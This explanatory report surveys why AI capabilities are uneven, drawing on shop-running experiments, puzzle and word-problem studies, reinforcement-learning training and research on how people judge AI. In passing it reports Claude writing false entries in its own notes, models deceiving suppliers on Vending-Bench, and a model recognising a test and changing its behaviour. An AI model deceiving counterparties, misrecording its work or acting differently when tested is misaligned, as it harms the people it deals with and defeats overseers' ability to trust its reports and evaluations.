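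The notes did not stop Claude from repeating mistakes. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claude agreed and announced it would eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic considered learning and memory substantial problems in this phase, but also suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

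Claude also added false information to its own records. It described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. After offering to deliver goods while wearing a blazer and tie, it recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never happened. Anthropic could not determine what triggered this. An invented note can do more harm than a missing one because the model may later treat it as fact.

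For the second phase, reported in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 and changed what the model could see. Claude now had a database of customers and orders, a web browser and a way to set reminders. The stock list always showed what Claude had paid for each item. Anthropic also told Claude to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Claude then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

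Losing weeks largely disappeared as the second phase went on. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic considered the required checks among the most effective changes.

A second AI agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two agents used the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

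Claude could still be fooled even with better records. An employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claude then announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. In another case, both agents were ready to lock in a price for a large purchase of onions in January, until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

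Later models have managed much longer jobs in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and restocks the machine, and it has tools for notes and reminders. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration.

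However, the final balance depends on much more than memory, and a newer model does not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 earned an average of $9,235, less than the $11,182 earned by its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. All three models in that report deceived suppliers, which may have raised their earnings.

*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in a test of running a vending machine for a year. Its low rank was partly due to what it remembered. The model recognised the test and even recalled details from the paper that describes it. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps and placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices.

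Real businesses have been harder. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes a shop where Andon Labs gave an agent $100,000 and a three-year lease. In its first two weeks the agent hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported losses at all 15 businesses that AI agents had devised and run. According to Faisal's (2026) *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five, with $1,000 for each business. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, without selling anything. Few new businesses would make a profit in 77 hours, so these losses are weak evidence about how well the models can manage one.

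### Misplaced clicks in the AI Village

AI Digest runs the AI Village, an ongoing experiment in which agents from several companies each have a computer and internet access, and share a chat. In a 2025 contest to earn the most from an online shop, Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of four with a profit of $22, compared with $126 for the winner, Claude Opus 4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about the contest in a blog post, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. It reported a publish button that did not respond, a drawing program that kept opening and files it could not reach. The human editors added that most of these "bugs" were Gemini's own mistakes, although its command line did have one real fault. Gemini's clicks landed in the wrong place because it was misusing a tool for locating objects on the screen.

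Some agents use a computer by receiving a picture of the screen and replying with the coordinates of a point to click. If the point is slightly off, the button does nothing or a different program opens. A broken website could produce the same result, so the agent needs to check where its click landed to know the cause. Gemini was misplacing its clicks when it published an appeal for help titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". A member of the project's staff eventually diagnosed the problem.

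Gemini's memory made the problem worse. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Gemini had recorded repeated faults in its notes, so it expected the next misplaced click to be a fault too. Other agents read its complaints and began to doubt their own computers. The Village ran only one copy of each model, so Tekofsky could not say whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have fallen into the same pattern.

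By the end of 2025, newer models were doing better. Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 chess games in a tournament where the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed eight. In September 2026, Furze judged in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra could mostly use a computer successfully. This was one consultant's view based on some simple tasks, but it suggests that misplaced clicks are less of an obstacle than before.

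Memory can still distort what an agent knows. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) traces the origin of an odd rule in Gemini 3.1's notes. The notes listed online discussions it had to avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Gemini had originally marked these discussions to avoid wasting time, because agents were talking to themselves in circles there. When it later compressed its notes to save space, it rewrote this as a threat to its sanity.

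Problems like this may have little to do with how well a model reasons at a given moment. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of earlier research, reports that old information interferes with recall of updates much more in models than in people. If a shop changes a price several times, a model may quote an old price even though the latest one is in its context window. A bigger window would not necessarily prevent that.

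### Which failures tools can remove

A tester can check whether a failure comes from the input by presenting the same problem in a form the model can read easily. If a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry" but counts them correctly once the letters are separated, it can count. Its first answer is weak evidence about its reasoning, and even weaker evidence about what it could do for someone who knows how to supply the missing information. If the model still fails when given all the facts in plain text, the failure has another cause.

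Zooming in on a picture works in much the same way as spelling out a word. A close-up of a clock spreads the hands over more patches, so less detail is lost. Zooming in will not help a model that can see two lines clearly but follows the wrong one after they cross. A program could do the counting for the grid of 150 digits, but the model would first have to copy the digits correctly, and one error could change the total.

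Agents can sometimes work without images. Tekofsky expects that agents that struggle with buttons and menus would do better if they could send typed commands directly to a program. DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, joined the AI Village with only a command line and won its chess tournament by running Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Only agents that used Stockfish delivered checkmate in the tournament. A test of how well the model plays chess unaided would have badly underestimated what it could do with a computer.

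The results from Project Vend are more mixed. Claude had been selling goods below cost without looking up the price, and a stock list that always showed the cost directly addressed this. The onion contract was a different problem, because Claude could have found the relevant law by searching the web but did not check, and it dropped the plan once it heard about the law. Compulsory checks can help with such failures if someone has foreseen what needs checking. Claude also failed to doubt an employee's story about a vote, which a database would not have prevented.

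Gemini 2.5 Pro kept blaming its environment in the AI Village even after staff fixed its computer in 2025. In 2026 it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that claimed proof of an intelligent adversary in the system, as AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts. It later switched to working mainly through typed commands. By November 2026 it had been active for more than 2,000 hours, and AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that was written by another AI model and may be inaccurate in places, says it still blamed its tools before checking them. It had recently reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its own test was flawed.

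## How training makes some skills strong and leaves others weak

Some mistakes remain even when a model has every fact it needs in plain text. In 2023, researchers asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. It answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2. It answered correctly when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32. The second calculation is no easier, but it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so its formula appears far more often on the internet.

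### Why common tasks and likely answers are easier

The two sums come from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. McCoy and colleagues argued that the problem a system developed to solve affects everything else it does, an idea they borrowed from biology. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, remembers places better than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food.

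A language model spends most of its training predicting internet text. The researchers therefore expected it to do better when a task is common in such text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expected a likely input to help too, but less. They expected all three effects even on tasks with a single correct answer, where likelihood ought to make no difference.

One of the tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 appears more than 100 times as often online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. Its answer for a shift of 12 was "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English with little connection to the coded message.

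| GPT-4's task | What varied | Accuracy when common or likely | Accuracy when rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a sentence with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations, shows how likely text can win over correct text:

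P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The probability of an answer, given the question, is proportional to how well the answer fits the question multiplied by how common the answer is as text. Suppose a model decodes a cipher roughly, so that the correct sentence fits the coded letters ten times better than a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 100 times more common, it is still ten times more probable. If more careful decoding made the correct sentence fit 10,000 times better, the correct sentence would be 100 times more probable. A model that has learned to predict text well should behave roughly as if it used this formula, though it doesn't calculate it explicitly.

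The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), reports the same patterns in five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3. It claims that some tasks are harder for a model than others of equal complexity, not that the model cannot do them. In most of the experiments the models had to answer straight away, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledged that the models would have been more accurate working step by step.

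All five models predate systems trained to reason at length. OpenAI previewed its first such system, o1, in September 2024, and the same team tested it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. When forming acronyms, it scored 100% with the first letter of each word and 99.9% with the second, although it wrote far more intermediate text for the second. The difference was larger on harder material. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

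o1 still did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, on all four tasks that tested for this effect. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that because o1 still generates its reasoning one token at a time, its working may be skewed towards likely text. They also suggest that it may favour lines of reasoning that lead to a plausible-looking answer.

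That retest is two years old, and the effect has probably shrunk since, but a related effect persists in models tested in 2026. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical counterpart. Accuracy fell in every model when rare words replaced common ones. The drop was small, but it can't be explained by rare words being split into more tokens, because it still averaged 2.7 percentage points among pairs with the same number of tokens. On one kind of sentence, where a clause separates the verb from its subject, rare words improved accuracy in all seven models that had only been pre-trained. Common words may bring misleading associations.

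### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

A model can also learn a method that works on nearly all the cases in its training data and fails on others. This is hard to demonstrate in commercial models because outsiders rarely know what they were trained on. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on a single subject.

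Bhatia used the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. Each solution was written as a sentence. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, each later token names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. A conventional program generated solutions for a million randomly chosen boards. A GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, was then trained only on these sentences to predict the next token.

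The trained model solved 99.9% of 3,000 random test boards. On 2,996 of them, it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed the rest. It could not have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the test boards were new to it.

Bhatia then gave the model a sliding-tile board that was one move from completion. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where the only correct output was a full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

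The cause is that the model trained on random boards, which are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would most likely include none. Every training solution passes through a position one move from the end, but the model saw those positions only as the result of a long list of moves, never written out as a starting board. It seems to have learned how to start unscrambling a board without learning to check whether the board needs it.

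As Bhatia points out, people do the opposite, managing the easy boards before the hard ones. Anyone who drew random boards at one per second would wait about 8,000 years to see one of those that defeated the model, so even a much larger random test would still have given it a near-perfect score. Large language models are trained on far more varied material than this model was, and the experiment cannot show how often they have similar blind spots. It does show that a model can get near-perfect results on hard cases while failing completely on easy ones, and that this needs no mysterious explanation.

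### Kiwis, sisters and other altered problems

Researchers look for shortcuts in commercial models by altering a familiar problem in a way that should make no difference. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals.

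The same team at Apple also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. Remarks like this cut accuracy by up to 65%, and showing a model eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers didn't restore it. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate solutions from their training data, where almost every number in a word problem is needed, rather than reasoning formally.

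Both findings now look much weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the original models, using statistics that allow for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. With only 100 original questions, a real drop could still miss significance, so the reanalysis weakens the case for a general decline but doesn't rule one out.

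*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests the effect of irrelevant remarks, which Długosz and colleagues left out. Apple had not released its problems containing such remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones for the retest. At first the models' accuracy fell much as it had in 2024. But many of the remarks were not clearly irrelevant. If a problem gives two prices for an item and says one applied last month, a careful reader could wonder which to use. GPT-5.5 checked each remark and classified only 117 as truly irrelevant. On those problems, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and even GPT-4o, a model from the original study, lost no more than about two points, a difference that could be due to chance.

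GPT-4o's recovery suggests that ambiguous wording caused much of the original drop, since the model had not improved. But the filtering may have made the test too easy, because a remark that one model readily recognises as irrelevant is probably one that other models can ignore too. A second checker, Claude Opus 4.6, disagreed with GPT-5.5 about many borderline cases, but Claude's looser selection, which kept 36% of the remarks, gave the same result.

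The results from another altered problem have held up better. Alice has N brothers and M sisters; how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the two numbers, keeping both at seven or below. GPT-4 was right in almost all of 60 tries with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another. The models had little trouble when asked how many girls there were in total. That answer is also M + 1, so neither the arithmetic nor the family relationships can explain the failures.

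The researchers then gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, extra training on examples of the Alice problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, including some with Bob in Alice's place, but it still failed on a close variant that mentions both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original problem became public, showed the same pattern, though the researchers had not trained it. It reliably solved the original problem but failed on the unpublished variant. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published problem was in Claude's training data.

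Early reasoning models did better on average but remained erratic. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 58.8% on a version of the Alice problem about friends. A smaller model derived from it scored 72.6% on the AIME but 0.3% on the same Alice problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly, though they may have seen similar problems in training. All of these models date from early 2025 or before. The best models of late 2026 are much steadier, but Humanity's First Exam found that they still sometimes solve three versions of an easy question and fail the fourth.

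### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training software has the model attempt the same problem several times, perhaps eight. A checker then marks each attempt by comparing the final answer with a key or by running the model's code against tests. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely.

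In a common version of the method, called group relative policy optimization, the size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

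Practice therefore helps most on problems that a model solves some of the time. One training method, DAPO, discards a model's attempts at a problem if they are all correct or all wrong. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes another method, which concentrates on the settings of a task where the model has the most room to improve. A model trained this way reached 71.8% accuracy on a task called DICE and made substantial progress on settings that the other methods left almost entirely unsolved.

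The model also has to succeed at least once before the software can reward a success. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is 57% when p is one in ten and 0.8% when p is one in a thousand. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this on small models that had learned only from simple text games. Each obstacle in these games has a usual tool, such as a key for a chest, but the tool sometimes stops working. Whether reinforcement learning taught a model to switch tools depended on how many groups of attempts contained a success.

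Reinforcement learning can therefore widen the unevenness that pre-training leaves behind. The internet contains a great deal of code and worked mathematics, so a model starts out able to solve some problems in both. Software can also check the answers quickly, exactly and at little cost, and developers can generate millions of new problems. Lean, for example, checks mathematical proofs. Some dangerous skills are just as easy to check. An attack on a practice computer either gains access or fails, so a developer can train a model to find security flaws in much the same way as it trains one to fix bugs.

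Running a shop gives a much poorer training signal. Profit is known only after months and thousands of decisions, and it doesn't show which decisions were mistakes. Advice to a grieving friend has no correct answer to check against. Developers can ask people to rate the replies or have another model grade them, but human ratings are slow and expensive, and both methods reward replies that look good to the grader. Rewarding such replies may help explain the discounts Claude gave away in Project Vend.

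Even in mathematics, a checker that looks only at the final answer misses mistakes in the reasoning. A model may make an error halfway through, drop it without comment and still earn the full reward for reaching the right number. According to *RFEval* (2026), current training of this kind can push models towards correct answers with incoherent reasoning.

### Solving a problem and marking a solution

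If training rewards correct answers regardless of the reasoning, a model might become much better at solving problems than at judging solutions. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested for this gap by giving nine models worked solutions that had the right answer but bad reasoning. The solutions had their steps in random order, lacked an essential step, used circular reasoning, or relied on a fact that the researchers had deleted from the question. The models marked each solution from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counted as spotting the flaw.

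All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded solutions well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. But when faulty reasoning led to the right answer, OpenAI's o1 spotted the flaw only 25.2% of the time and GPT-5 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The student wrote that a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" required the number of trucks to be 20, but never derived that number. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks, crediting the student with an equation that the student had not written and treating the invented principle as a harmless matter of style.

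Sun and colleagues also tested 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of the problems and spotted 74.5% of the flaws in solutions with right answers. This gap of about six points was far smaller than most models' gap, but Claude Fable 5 still marked solutions more accurately than people did. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they saw only primary-school problems, while the models also had to mark harder ones. People did little better than chance at noticing a missing step, which was also the flaw that models handled worst. Some of these failures may reflect a reasonable willingness to fill in the step.

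A further experiment shows that the correct answer itself misleads the models. In four models with public weights, the researchers replaced the internal values produced by a right answer with those produced by a wrong one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected more than half of the flawed solutions they had previously accepted. They had apparently been checking the answer instead of the reasoning.

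Sun and colleagues blame training that rewards only outcomes, but they did not compare models trained in different ways. They also found that models trained specifically to judge individual steps failed in a similar way, which complicates their explanation. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored better, so some companies may already have found a partial remedy. For now, a model's skill at producing proofs is weak evidence that it can check them, which matters to anyone who plans to have one AI system check another's work.

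### Do models generalise worse than people?

In the autumn of 2025, Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. He called this a fundamental problem. Mitchell, who quotes him in The Yale Review, connects the weakness to the way models learn by passively predicting text, whereas people explore, intervene in the world and care about the results. Song and colleagues likewise trace some failures to next-token training, which favours completing patterns over deliberate reasoning.

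The opposing view is that models are weak where developers have supplied too little data or training. Epoch AI describes a version of this view, a "contingent" world in which companies pay to improve each ability separately. Results from the past two years lend the view some support. Practice with checkable problems turned mathematics from a weakness into a strength. According to the online review *AI in 2025*, models with smaller pre-training runs and better later training outdid those with the largest runs of that period.

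The two views have different implications for judging danger. If missing data explains the gaps, a developer can usually pay to remove a particular weakness, so today's weaknesses offer little lasting protection. If Sutskever is right, fixing one weakness leaves the system just as likely to fail in the next unfamiliar situation, which is a hazard both for people who rely on it and for any plan it tries to carry out itself.

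Much of the evidence fits both views. A system that generalises poorly needs examples of nearly everything, so it will be weak where examples are scarce, and adding examples will help. The 15-puzzle model supports the second view because its training data lacked easy boards. It also supports Sutskever, because a person who had watched a million solutions would recognise a board that started out solved, even if none of those solutions had started that way.

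To decide between the views, researchers would have to measure how many examples a model needs to learn a skill and how well that skill transfers. They could invent a task, teach it to people and to a large model, and test both on altered versions. If Sutskever is right, the model will need many more examples than people and will improve mainly on versions close to the one it practised. If the skill transferred as well in the model as in people after similar practice, missing data would be the better explanation.

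The extra training on the Alice problem was a small test of this kind, and its result favours Sutskever, since the improvement didn't carry over to a close variant. However, Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and training any small model on one template may teach it little more than the template. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives a reason to expect a different result from larger models. In its experiments, which mixed examples of a special task into pre-training text at a controlled rate, larger models learned rare tasks that smaller models missed, although both had seen them equally often. How much a model learns from its examples therefore depends partly on its size, so a shortfall in small models need not persist in larger ones. But the experiments tested only new examples of the same task, not altered versions, and didn't compare the models with humans.

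It is also hard to find a task that is truly new to a large model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used abstract logic problems meant to have no familiar content. Gemini 3.1 worked out that one was a disguised problem about colouring the points of a network, and reasoned about it in those terms. Uncovering the disguise was itself difficult reasoning, though a sceptic could say the model was falling back on a known pattern. Researchers can rule out familiarity only if they know what the model was trained on. That is easy with a puzzle solver trained from scratch, and possible with the few larger models whose training text is public. For the most capable systems, researchers would need the cooperation of the companies that built them.

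## How people generalise from a machine's successes and mistakes

Most people who form an opinion of a language model have seen it do only a few things, so they have to guess how well it would do everything else. When people judge each other this way, they consider how hard each task is. Someone who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus, and someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions.

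A calculation shows why this rule works for people. Suppose half the applicants to a school are strong at mathematics and half are weak. Strong applicants solve an easy problem 98% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while weak applicants solve the easy one 80% of the time and the hard one 15%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an applicant is strong after they solve or fail a single problem.

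| Result | Chance that the applicant is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves the hard problem | 80% |
| Solves the easy problem | 55% |
| Fails the hard problem | 32% |
| Fails the easy problem | 9% |

Failing the easy problem is the most damaging result, and solving the hard one is the most impressive. But to judge applicants this way, the school has to know which problems they find hard. These percentages would not apply to a language model given the same two problems, because the "easy" problem might be the harder one for the model.

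### What one answer leads people to expect

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured how people use one answer they have seen to predict performance on other questions, a process the researchers call the human generalization function. Volunteers recruited online read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get it right. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from law to arithmetic.

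When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. They therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates, and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when a person's estimate would change. Given one pair that changed most people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A formula based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time.

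BERT's predictions suggest that mistakes change people's minds more often than successes do. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance that people would revise their expectations was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer might.

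People use a model for what they think it can do, so a better model can make more mistakes in practice. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One gets every arithmetic question right but fails at everything else. The other also gets every multivariable calculus question right, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who gives the weaker model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. If the same user sees the stronger model handle advanced calculus and trusts it with all three subjects equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

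Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They compared each model's answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold, scored the match from 0 to 1, and varied the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight (0.569) for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely than not to be right, but lowest (0.379) for a user who would demand 99% confidence. They concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

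The evidence for that reversal is weak. At the 99% setting, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the scores are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on predicted beliefs rather than real decisions about when to use a model. The low scores are more informative than the small differences between them. Nearly all the weight at that setting falls on questions the model got wrong, so a score near 0.38 means people would have given it roughly a 60% chance of getting those questions right.

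### Easy failures and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the rule about difficulty to machines. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each as the share of adult volunteers who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time (August 2023). It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how hard people found a problem barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

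Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's, with small payments for accuracy.

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Predicted success of ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

People overestimated ChatGPT on problems that are easy for people and underestimated it on hard ones. They made some allowance for the difference between people and machines, since the performance they predicted fell only half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person as the problems got harder.

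Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their forecast for another, which was always a hard one. According to the fitted trend, a success on a problem most people fail raised the forecast about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy problem. A failure on an easy problem lowered it about five points more than a failure on a hard one. Difficulty mattered more for successes, perhaps because a hard problem seems a better guide than an easy one to performance on another hard problem.

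Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection, and describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (actual difficulty for AI)

The weight λ runs from 0, for someone who ignores human difficulty, to 1, for someone who relies on it completely. In this formula, the mistake is to judge a task's difficulty for a model by its difficulty for humans. It can be reasonable to conclude that a model is weak because it fails an easy task, provided that "easy" means easy for models, as it does in Epoch AI's index.

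The human scale misleads more for some models and tasks than for others. Dreyfuss and Raux's result comes from GPT-3.5, an old model, and they caution that it does not describe AI in general. In Humanity's First Exam, the human and model scales tended to run in opposite directions, though they might agree better on a less selective set of questions.

Experience corrects some of the error. In a further experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should solve a problem, and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. After 60 choices, participants decided who should handle ten more problems of each kind. Giving people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones would produce the most correct answers, an average of 14.4 out of 20, compared with 13.2 from the AI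 alone.

The AI's presentation affected the choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found that 34% of participants gave the AI everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain black box. The share who chose the best plan was 55% with the chatbot and 73% with the black box. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a humanlike manner seems to encourage people to apply the human rule.

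In a field experiment, about 900 current or expecting parents saw real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, had misunderstood the question. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others saw stranger mistakes, comparable to answering that question with a brand of baby food. A separate group of parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

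The strange mistakes reduced parents' trust in the chatbot, Dewey, by 75% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes. Only 1.3% of the first group went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who turned away because of a strange mistake were probably giving up a good source of advice.

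Using 24 short tasks in easy and difficult versions, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found a related error: people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. It concerns savings in time and effort, whereas the earlier tests measured whether people could predict correct answers. Vafa and colleagues expected the human generalization function to change as people understood language models better. People have had about three more years of practice since Dreyfuss and Raux ran their prediction experiment, and may now be less surprised by an odd mistake.

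### How averages mislead a careful user

People could still misjudge AI even if they stopped assuming that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) imagines a perfectly rational user who knows how good a model is overall but not where it is reliable.

Tasks in this theory are points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points and guesses the rest by drawing straight lines between them. The correct answers themselves wander randomly along the line, following what mathematicians call Brownian motion, so the further apart two tasks are, the more their answers tend to differ. If a task lies at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b on the other, the expected squared error is

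error = ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest midway between two of them.

Gans compares this to a bridge resting on pylons, with planks that sag more on longer spans and the sag representing error. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The average error within a span is one-sixth of its length, so the user should expect an error of 6.8/6, or 1.13. Someone who went by the average span would expect 5/6, or 0.83.

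That difference can decide whether the AI is worth using. Gans sets the value of relying on an answer at 1 − error/q, where q is the error the user can tolerate, and the value of not using the AI at zero. High stakes make q smaller. If q is 1, a user who goes by the average span expects to gain 0.17 per task but loses 0.13. A user who could see the pylons, and relied on the AI only on short spans, would gain an average of 0.67 per task on those spans.

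The main result covers known points that fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of distance (a different λ from the one in the projection formula). The average gap is then 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of length 2/λ. A user who cannot see the gaps should rely on the AI only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Using the average gap would give a threshold of 1/(6λ), half the correct value. Doubling λ halves the average error, but the average task still falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap. Benchmark scores can therefore rise steadily while the remaining failures stay just as hard to predict.

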